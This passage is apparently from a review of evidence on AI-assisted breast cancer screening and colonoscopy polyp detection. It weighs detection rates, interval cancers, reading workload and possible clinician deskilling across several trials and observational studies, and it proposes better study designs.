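Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the woman, but the number with the lowest grade, the least dangerous kind, did not increase. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, was the main exception to the overall increase. Radiologists found 31 with AI and 40 without. Relying on an AI system that was weak at detecting this type might produce such a result, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues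 cite an earlier study that found no sign that AI gave lobular cancers lower scores.

The benefit seems to have grown during the trial. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. Subtracting the interim results from the final totals leaves roughly 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without it among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the AI, and perhaps trusted it more after learning what happened to the women they recalled. If so, their growing trust did no harm overall. But the detection rate without AI also fell, which greater trust in AI can't explain, so some of the change was probably chance.

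### Interval cancers as a test of careless reading

A higher detection rate doesn't rule out careless reading. Suppose radiologists find 100 more cancers because the AI marks them, but overlook 24 others because it doesn't. The programme reports 76 extra cancers, and nobody notices the 24 at the time. Many of the overlooked cancers will later become interval cancers, which cause symptoms and are diagnosed before the next screening. The rate of interval cancers is therefore the outcome most likely to reveal careless reading, and it was the main outcome of the MASAI trial.

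*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes them acknowledging that the trial was too small to show that AI reduces interval cancers.

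This is good evidence against a large safety-net effect. In the AI group, most mammograms had only one reader, and that reader knew the AI's score. Either change could have caused readers to miss more cancers, yet interval cancers did not clearly increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), although the researchers present these comparisons as descriptive.

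MASAI is weaker evidence against a small effect of careless reading, because clear misses are a minority of interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that the first readers had missed 8 of the cancers (17%), another 19 had shown minimal signs, and 19 had been invisible. If 17% of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group were also clear misses, that would be about 16 cancers. Careless reading that increased clear misses by half would add only 8 interval cancers, a rise of about 9%. MASAI could not have detected that increase, particularly if the AI was preventing other interval cancers at the same time.

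A slow-growing cancer that a radiologist overlooks may also cause no symptoms before the next screening. It then counts as a screen-detected cancer in the next round, and MASAI covered only one round.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but the AI group also had more cancers, 420 compared with 355 in the control group, including interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, so unless the difference is due to chance, the extra 65 must be cancers that screening with AI found early and that went undetected in the control group for two years. Finding them raises sensitivity whether or not it helps the women, since some would have become dangerous later but others might never have.

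### Normal labels and safety-net alerts in Germany

The PRAIM study tested a different arrangement in Germany's national screening programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used viewing software from the German company Vara, which employed some of the paper's authors.

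The software labelled 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It classed about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and if the radiologist called one of these normal, it showed a safety-net alert with the suspicious area marked. It did not classify the rest. Because the alert comes after the radiologist's own decision, it can't direct the search or persuade the radiologist to dismiss something the AI left unmarked, but the "normal" label comes before that decision and could do both.

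| Examinations with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| AI classed as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts they saw, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those the AI did not classify. If each of the 2,233 alerts added the difference, they took about 43 hours in total, or 13 minutes for each cancer found. This estimate excludes consensus meetings and further tests, but it is still a short time to spend on finding a cancer.

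Eisemann and colleagues say that the radiologists would have missed these 204 cancers without the alerts, but counting every cancer found after an alert may overstate how many the alerts added. The second radiologist might have noticed some of them, and a single suspicious reading is enough to send a case to a consensus meeting. A radiologist who expected an alert might also have searched less carefully, and so needed the alert to find a cancer they would once have found unaided.

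Comparing the two groups avoids this problem, since any cancers missed through careless reading would lower the AI group's total. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3, though the difference could be due to chance.

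The adjustment matters a great deal because the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination and could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the examinations labelled normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. The AI group therefore received more of the easy examinations. The research team learned of this while collecting data and had to change its planned analysis.

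Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%, and the AI group had the higher recall rate. The adjusted analysis compared examinations that had the same pair of readers and the same AI label. This correction is reasonable, and several alternative methods gave similar results. But it can't remove differences the researchers didn't measure, such as those created when a radiologist switches software after a first glance at a worrying image. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, a larger share than in MASAI, and the increase in invasive cancers alone was not statistically significant.

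PRAIM still provides some evidence about the safety-net effect, because the software classified the examinations in both groups. Among the examinations it labelled normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so the label may have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, while the alerts helped them find up to 204 that they would otherwise have missed.

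This pattern is weak evidence that the label made radiologists less careful. The difference is barely larger than chance would produce, and radiologists may have read the more worrying "normal" examinations in their usual software. They also recalled slightly more women in this category when they used AI (12.3 per 1,000 examinations, compared with 10.8 without it), which doesn't suggest that they dismissed these mammograms without considering them.

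The radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read a mammogram labelled normal and 30 seconds to read one without a label. But mammograms labelled normal are probably easier to read anyway, and the researchers could time readings only in the AI group, so it is unknown how long the same radiologists would have taken without the label.

PRAIM's researchers have not yet reported interval cancers, and they don't know how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct. Some probably were, judging by *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of 50,000 British women in which AI replaced the second reader. When readers and AI disagreed, human arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it for some women who later had an interval cancer or a cancer found at the next screening.

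### Colonoscopy in everyday practice

The largest study of AI in colonoscopy comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which installed GI Genius, a CADe system made by Medtronic, at 42 randomly selected facilities. Researchers compared these with 97 others. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports the results for more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

| | ADR before | ADR after |
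|---|---|---|
| Facilities with CADe | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| Facilities without CADe | 51.8% | 51.1% |

The adenoma detection rate rose by 4.2 percentage points at facilities with computer-aided detection and fell by 0.7 points elsewhere. The difference of 4.9 points means endoscopists found an adenoma in about one more patient in every 20. The researchers compared facilities with and without the device, so the result includes endoscopists who left it switched off. The study is therefore a realistic test of what a health service gains from buying the device.

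Weaker endoscopists improved too. Of those at CADe facilities whose ADR had been below 40%, 55% later reached 40% or more. So did 20% of comparable endoscopists at other facilities, who had no new device, perhaps because an unusually poor result tends to be followed by a more typical one. The benefit did not vary with how long ago the endoscopist had qualified. CADe did not increase the detection of sessile serrated lesions, a flatter kind of growth that can also become cancer.

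Trials among experienced endoscopists have been less encouraging. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* describes a trial at five German private practices, with 914 patients and ten endoscopists who had each done more than 10,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate was 34.5% with EndoMind, a computer-aided detection system, and 32.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

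The German result is compatible with the American one. The researchers had planned their study around an increase of nine points, and they estimate that confirming an effect as small as the one they saw would have taken over 6,000 patients in each group. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of roughly 4.5 points to a gain of 7.7. An effect as large as the one at the Veterans facilities is well inside this range.

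A more serious doubt is whether the additional adenomas matter. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two randomised trials in people whose stool tests had found traces of blood. Spada and colleagues found that CADe raised the ADR and the number of adenomas per patient but not the detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer. The larger CADILLAC trial also found no increase in advanced growths. Endoscopists in both trials already found many without help, so there may have been few left for the software to find.

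Removing small adenomas also has a downside, because patients who have had them may need more frequent colonoscopies. Partly for this reason, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends CADe only weakly, and heise online notes that the American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation for or against it.

The ADR also can't be used to detect careless searching as interval cancers can, because it doesn't fall if an endoscopist finds one adenoma and misses two others in the same patient. Puig and Pellisé therefore propose also counting adenomas per colonoscopy. This count rose with CADe in Spada's trial, which suggests that endoscopists didn't stop searching after the first adenoma, though it doesn't measure how many they missed. The equivalent of an interval cancer is a bowel cancer that appears after a colonoscopy found none, and large studies tracking these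 cancers are still under way.

### False alarms and switching the software off

CADe may achieve less in everyday practice because endoscopists use it differently there. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 endoscopists at different career stages after a Canadian trial. Early-career endoscopists welcomed the software's help and often responded to every alert, even for tiny growths that may not have mattered. Mid-career endoscopists relied mainly on their own search, used the software as a secondary check and learned to ignore its false alarms. Most late-career endoscopists stopped using it. They found its on-screen boxes distracting and said it rarely showed them a polyp they had missed.

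An older study that Barkun and colleagues cite counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, usually caused by folds in the bowel wall or by the bowel's contents. Most disappear quickly and take little time, but each can draw the endoscopist's eyes away from the area they were searching. In a survey at the Veterans facilities, half of the endoscopists who responded thought there were too many false alarms, yet 77.4% supported using the software.

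False alarms could therefore reduce the benefit of CADe by distracting endoscopists who leave it on and leading others to turn it off, which also removes any safety-net effect. But false alarms probably don't explain the German result, since heise online reports a false-positive rate of only 2.2% for EndoMind.

Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how career stage affects the use of CADe, and the Veterans study is evidence against a strong effect. Endoscopists who had qualified long ago benefited no less from having the software, though they should have benefited less if most senior American endoscopists had switched it off. None of the Canadians said they relied on the software alone to find polyps. But they may not have noticed a change in their own searching, so this doesn't show that they searched as thoroughly as before.

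### How hard the readers worked

All of these studies count what a person and an AI system found together, and very different behaviour can produce the same count. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI flags 85 of them. One radiologist searches every image carefully but distrusts the AI, and finds 75 of the flagged cancers and 5 of the others. Another looks only where the AI has flagged something, and finds 80 of the flagged cancers and none of the others. Both find 80 of the 100 cancers, a sensitivity of 80%.

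The difference would matter if a software update caused the AI to flag only 60 of the cancers. The first radiologist could still find some of the other 40. At the same rates as before, the first would find about 66 cancers in total and the second about 56. A good trial result therefore doesn't guarantee that the radiologist would notice if the AI became less accurate.

To measure the safety-net effect, researchers would have to compare how many of the unflagged cancers people find with and without AI. MASAI can't show this, because nobody ran the AI on the control group's mammograms. PRAIM comes closest, with its 20 and 25 cancers among examinations labelled normal, but radiologists chose which software to use, which makes the comparison unreliable. A randomised trial could settle the question cheaply by running the AI on the control group's mammograms and hiding the results from the radiologists.

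In the Veterans study, the adenoma detection rate doesn't separate adenomas that the software pointed out from those the endoscopist would have found anyway. The rate may have risen because endoscopists searched as hard as before with some help from the software, or because they searched less hard and the software more than made up for it.

A patient being screened is better off if the radiologist and the AI together find more cancers, even if the radiologist searches less carefully. The radiologist's own effort becomes important when the AI fails or when the radiologist has to work without it.

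### Whether the oversight tax can be negative

MASAI's radiologists did 48,444 fewer readings and found more cancers. At about 50 seconds per reading, the average in PRAIM's AI group, this would save around 670 hours of work. The real saving was probably smaller, because many of the skipped readings were of low-risk mammograms, which take less time. Even so, the remaining readings would have had to take 79% longer on average to cancel out the saving. In the eye-tracking study of 12 breast radiologists described earlier, readings took only about 5% longer with AI.

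A programme with AI and human review needed less reading time than one with human review alone, because it removed most of the second readings. In this sense the oversight tax was negative. The programme with AI still required 61,248 human readings, which are extra work due to oversight if the alternative is to let the AI decide by itself.

PRAIM estimated what would happen if nobody read the examinations that the AI labelled normal. Radiologists would have 56.7% fewer to read, and the detection rate would be 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher. In the AI group, radiologists read 154,891 examinations labelled normal and found 20 cancers, or one in about 7,700. That is a lot of reading for each cancer found, although the 20 women would presumably have wanted it done. The estimate assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations in the same way as before.

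The saving depends even more on how many times a country's radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In MASAI, radiologists did 1.15 readings per woman with AI and 2.07 without it. In the United States, mammograms usually get only one reading, so a clinic that adopted MASAI's procedure would need about 15% more readings than it does now, though it might also find more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Detection in that study was 13.8% higher with AI, and the recall rate did not change significantly.

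MASAI's AI group also had 83 more recalls and 65 more consensus meetings, which added little work compared with the readings saved. The price of the software could matter more, and Hernström and colleagues are still assessing whether AI-assisted screening is worth its cost. No one yet knows whether it saves lives. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that existing studies measure detection and workload rather than deaths. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) adds that MASAI's readers had moderate to high experience, so programmes with less experienced readers may not get the same results.

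In colonoscopy the oversight tax is positive because CADe adds work without replacing anyone. Examinations in Spada's trial took very slightly longer with the software, and endoscopists have more small adenomas to remove and more patients to see again. Health services that buy CADe take on this work in the hope of preventing cancers, but no trial has yet shown that CADe prevents them.

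## Whether endoscopists get worse without AI after using it

To find out whether using AI makes doctors worse at their work, researchers have to measure how well those doctors perform with the AI switched off. Three studies of colonoscopy have done so, with different results. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that, in colonoscopies done without AI, experienced Polish endoscopists detected adenomas in fewer patients after their centres started using it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear change in Norwegian endoscopists' performance after they stopped using the software. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that detection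 without AI held steady or improved over three years at a Japanese hospital.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after CADe arrived; afterwards the date decided whether it was on | Before, during and after CADe, always in that order | CADe in half of the examination rooms for three years |
| People | 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres | 6 experienced and 7 inexperienced endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics | 53 endoscopists at one Japanese hospital |
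| Colonoscopies | 1,443 without AI and 734 with it | 5,013 | 4,712 |
| Measure | ADR | Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | ADR over time |
| Unaided result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Inexperienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after. Neither change significant | Improved among endoscopists with a high ADR, unchanged among the others |

Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance caused by relying on a system. A fall alone does not show deskilling, because something other than the AI may have caused it.

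### The fall in Poland

The four Polish centres installed ENDO-AID, an Olympus CADe system, in November and December 2021. They were taking part in a trial that turned the software on or off automatically by date, so endoscopists could not choose when to use it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to allow time for people to get used to the system. The endoscopists averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

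Before the AI software was installed, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). With the software on, the ADR was 25.3%.

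Other trials usually compare colonoscopies with and without AI over the same months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that if using AI makes endoscopists worse without it, these trials exaggerate AI's benefit because their control groups do unusually badly. In Poland, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, but both were below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, objects that the claim of exaggerated benefit is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's control group had used AI.

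The Veterans study described earlier avoids the problem because its comparison facilities had no CADe, and detection rose by 4.9 points relative to them. This result also makes it hard to attribute the whole change in Poland to AI. If AI caused all of it, installing AI lowered detection there even on the days when it was on, from 28.4% to 25.3%, though that smaller fall could be due to chance. At the Veterans facilities, overall detection rose even though endoscopists could leave the device off. Either AI had an unusually bad effect in Poland, or something else also lowered detection there.

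### What else changed at the Polish centres

Turning the AI on or off by date allows a fair comparison between days with and without it after installation. It doesn't help test the claim that endoscopists lost skill, which depends on comparing one autumn with the following winter.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, between the two periods the study compared, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier or more tired endoscopists might find fewer adenomas with or without AI.

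The workload may have grown much less than these figures suggest, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the endoscopists who did more of those were no longer doing screening. The earlier count may also be incomplete. Budzyń and colleagues say they included all eligible colonoscopies, but the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 in the first period. Such similar numbers suggest a target of about 200 per centre, which they don't mention.

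The change in patients is a more serious problem than the workload. People who had been on a waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59 in the second period, which should lower the ADR, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The analysis adjusted for both, but it divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases. Zhou thinks some differences between the two groups of patients probably remain. She also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends drawing the camera back through the bowel, when most of the searching happens.

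The number of adenomas found is weak evidence that the patients did differ. If endoscopists had begun to miss a third of adenomas at random, adenomas per colonoscopy would have fallen more steeply than the ADR, because patients with several adenomas would usually still count towards the ADR. In Poland, both fell by about a fifth (adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.54 to 0.43), as one would expect if a fifth fewer patients had adenomas. But the same pattern could occur if endoscopists searched well in most examinations and very badly in a few, and the counts are too imprecise to rule out a steeper fall in adenomas per colonoscopy.

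The centres also differed a great deal. The figures for the second period at each centre follow from the totals in the paper.

| Centre | ADR before | ADR after, without AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Centre 3 accounts for much of the result. In the other centres, the ADR fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. The ADR also fell much further among the five female endoscopists (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 men (from 25.2% to 22.4%).

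Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, concludes that the best performers may be at the greatest risk. But Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean, the tendency for more typical results to follow unusually good ones, could explain the large drops at the better centres.

Individual results are even less reliable. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 colonoscopies each before AI was installed and 34 without it afterwards, so chance alone could move one person's ADR by nearly 20 points. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist quoted by GI & Hepatology News, says his own ADR could vary by 8% or more by chance in so few examinations. This is a good reason to ignore the individual figures, but a weaker objection to the overall fall, since much of the random variation averages out over 1,443 patients.

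Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. Endoscopists found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), and they found six cancers before and eight afterwards. Siddique finds this reassuring for patients and attributes it to the fact that cancers and large polyps are easier to see. But with so few cancers, the study could only have detected a very large change in cancer detection.

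Three letters about the study appeared in the same journal in December 2025. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that because the AI was detecting polyps, the endoscopists may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals let the unaided ability disappear. In another, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov raise concerns about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that the ADR does not count.

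In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that skill loss might be greater for these lesions, which take more mental effort to recognise. They call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say the field must now determine whether the effect is genuine. Budzyń and Romańczyk were less cautious in an interview with GI & Hepatology News, where they said the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the result as a signal, its label for findings that rest on a single study or a design open to other explanations.

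### Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after CADe

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at a university hospital, a local hospital and a private clinic between November 2021 and June 2025. Each first worked without CADe, then with the GI Genius system, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Those who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study counted as experienced.

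The outcome measured was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's quality registry uses this instead of the adenoma detection rate (ADR) because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue. However, it depends on the endoscopist's estimate of polyp size, and it leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which computer-aided detection (CADe) is especially good at finding.

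| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before CADe | During CADe | After CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they used CADe. Pedersen and colleagues had expected both groups to improve with the software and to keep the improvement after losing it. They conclude that endoscopists neither gained nor lost skill.

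Their confidence intervals do not rule out a decline almost as large as the Polish one for either experienced or inexperienced endoscopists. For experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. For inexperienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), which runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of nearly 7.

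The study was also too small to give reliable results for each group separately. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives about twice that number.

The inexperienced endoscopists' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3% almost entirely because of a change in who did the examinations, rather than lasting improvement. The three of the seven who had found polyps least often in the first phase did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last. If all seven had kept their first-phase detection rates, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

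The odds ratio of 1.03 adjusts for this, but not for differences between patients. In the last phase, the inexperienced group's patients were older (a median of 61 instead of 56) and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15% instead of 26%). In this study, endoscopists found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with inflammatory bowel disease. The new mix of patients should therefore have raised the detection rate. It did not rise, so the endoscopists may have become slightly worse at finding polyps.

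The fixed order creates a similar difficulty. For inexperienced endoscopists, the last phase came an average of about 17 months after the first. People who are still learning would ordinarily improve over that time, and that improvement could offset a loss caused by AI. This matters less for the experienced group, who had less left to learn and reached the last phase after about ten months.

### Three years at a Japanese hospital

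Okumura and colleagues studied a hospital in Yokohama that had installed CADe in half of its examination rooms. The same endoscopists worked with and without it from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers excluded 13,245 of the hospital's 18,962 colonoscopy patients, for reasons such as known polyps or an examination by a novice. They then matched patients from the two kinds of room by age, sex, reason for the examination and how well the bowel had been cleaned, which left 2,356 patients in each group.

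In a conference abstract, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported that endoscopists had an ADR of 40.5% with CADe and 32.4% without it. To look for deskilling, they scored the examinations without CADe in blocks of 50 against set limits for acceptable performance. They scored "high detectors", whose ADR had been at least 25% before the hospital introduced CADe, separately from "low detectors", whose ADR had been below 25%. High detectors did better than the acceptable limit, which the team interprets as faster learning. Low detectors showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) says in summary that detection without CADe was at least maintained among all 53 endoscopists.

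This is fairly good evidence against a steady decline over three years of use. It is weaker evidence that CADe taught the endoscopists anything, because the hospital had no group who never used it, and three years of practice might have produced the same improvement. Endoscopists who started above 25% might also beat the limit without learning anything, depending on where the researchers set it.

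An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study took place at a single centre, left out beginners, and had developers of the CADe system on its team. The editorial also misreports the Polish study, describing the decline as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, though everyone in that study was highly experienced.

In February 2026 the journal published a letter with a more worrying interpretation. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that endoscopists in the Japanese study found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger, more high-grade adenomas (those with the most abnormal cells) and more invasive cancers in the rooms without CADe. The rate of invasive cancer in those rooms was more than double the rate in rooms with CADe. They suggest that CADe draws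 endoscopists' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

*Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team's answer, gives the numbers behind two of these comparisons. Endoscopists found 72 high-grade adenomas with CADe (3.0%) and 79 without it (4.6%), and 16 invasive cancers with CADe (0.7%) and 31 without it (1.8%). Both differences in percentage are highly significant.

These percentages appear to be shares of all the growths that endoscopists found, because they don't match the number of patients. That makes the comparison misleading, because CADe helps endoscopists find many more small growths, and dangerous ones then become a smaller share of the total even if nobody misses any. Per 100 patients, endoscopists found nearly the same number of high-grade adenomas with CADe (3.1) as without it (3.4). The differences by size may also shrink when counted per patient.

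The difference in cancers remains, at 0.7 per 100 patients with CADe and 1.3 without it. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 25. But if the two groups had equal numbers of cancers, endoscopists using CADe must have missed about 15 of 31. The cancers averaged 2 cm across, and it's hard to believe that on-screen boxes made experienced doctors miss half of them. The reply's explanation, that the patients differed in some way the matching did not capture, is more plausible. For example, patients with worrying symptoms might have gone more often to rooms without CADe.

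The reply also suggests that endoscopists may have learned from CADe and applied that skill in the other rooms. This might help explain why unaided detection didn't decline, but it can't explain the cancers, since the same people should have been just as skilled with the software on.

### Why the three studies disagree

Pedersen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to timing. The Polish study measured unaided colonoscopies during a period when endoscopists used AI on other days, while the Norwegian study measured them after endoscopists had stopped using it. If AI makes people less careful only while they are using it regularly, only the Polish study would detect the effect. The Norwegian study has no unaided examinations from the period when endoscopists were using AI, so it can't show whether their unaided performance fell and then recovered.

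But timing does not explain the Japanese result, because those endoscopists also switched between examinations with and without CADe, and did so for three years instead of three months. The Japanese analysis was better at detecting a gradual decline than a sudden drop in the first few weeks, so it might have missed a brief early dip, but it was less likely to miss one that persisted.

The Norwegian endoscopists may also have been less likely to get worse without CADe because they had little chance to come to depend on it. The experienced ones found no more polyps with CADe than without it, perhaps because they paid it little attention. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some endoscopists found its sound signal especially disturbing.

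Chance may explain part of the disagreement. The odds ratios for experienced endoscopists were 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 in Norway, and two studies of this size would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time even if the true effect were the same in both. A true fall in detection of three or four percentage points would fit both results, if the two studies' measures of detection are comparable. The researchers' expectations are less likely to explain the disagreement, because Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo is an author of both papers and of the Japanese team's conference abstract.

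Together, the studies suggest that the Polish figure overstates the effect of AI. The Polish study found the largest fall, was the shortest, and took place while the centres' patients were changing. A smaller or temporary loss is still possible.

### Lost skill and lower effort

Even a real fall in unaided detection could have two causes. Endoscopists may have lost skill and no longer recognise some adenomas however hard they try, or they may still have the skill but search less carefully than they used to, even on days without AI. Either would lower the adenoma detection rate (ADR), but an endoscopist who has lost skill needs practice, while one who is making less effort needs a reason to search properly.

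| | Lost skill | Lower effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided detection falls | over months or years | within days or weeks |
| On a scored test without AI, endoscopists do | worse than before | as well as before |
| After the AI is gone for good, detection recovers | slowly, with practice | quickly |

The Polish result fits lower effort better than skill loss. Osmani doubts that doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Bhuta reasons that AI could weaken polyp detection only by teaching doctors to pay less attention. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that endoscopists became less motivated, less focused and less responsible, which mainly describes lower effort, despite the word "deskilling" in their paper's title. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less when CADe was on,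 but that experiment did not test whether the change persisted after the software was turned off.

Endoscopists may also perform worse without AI out of habit, even if they have not lost the ability to recognise an adenoma or decided to work less hard. Those who have learned to hold their gaze still and wait for the AI to mark a possible polyp with a box may keep doing so when the AI is off. They may not notice the change, and a reminder might be enough to correct it.

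Endoscopists might also try harder on days without AI, because they know that nothing will catch their mistakes. The extra effort could keep their ADR steady even if their skill had declined. The Norwegian and Japanese studies can't exclude this, because neither measured effort separately from detection.

### A trial that could separate them

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works both with and without AI, in random order. This design would address most of the objections to their own study. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, endoscopists who use it first will carry that loss into the period without it, and the comparison will underestimate the harm.

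A better design would randomly divide endoscopists into two groups. Both would first work without AI for several months to establish their normal detection rates. One group would then use CADe on randomly chosen days for a year or more, while the other continued without it. Comparing the two groups' unaided colonoscopies from the same months would remove the effect of seasons, waiting lists and suspended programmes, as long as both groups saw similar patients. The CADe group would then stop using it entirely, to show whether detection recovered and how fast.

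To separate skill from effort, the researchers could tell endoscopists on some randomly chosen days without AI that an expert would review the recording. Endoscopists who had only been searching less carefully should then return to their old standard, while those who had lost skill could improve only a little. The invented figures below show how the results might look.

| ADR without AI | Ordinary days | Days with expert review |
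|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists who never used AI | 28% | 30% |
| Endoscopists who used AI and make less effort | 22% | 30% |
| Endoscopists who used AI and have lost skill | 22% | 24% |

Researchers could also run the software on the recordings afterwards and have experts check what it marked, to count the polyps that appeared on screen without the endoscopist reacting. They could measure how long the endoscopist took and how much of the bowel wall came into view. If attention had moved from spotting polyps to steering the camera, as van de Sande and colleagues suggest, endoscopists who had used AI should expose more of the bowel wall but overlook more of the polyps on it.

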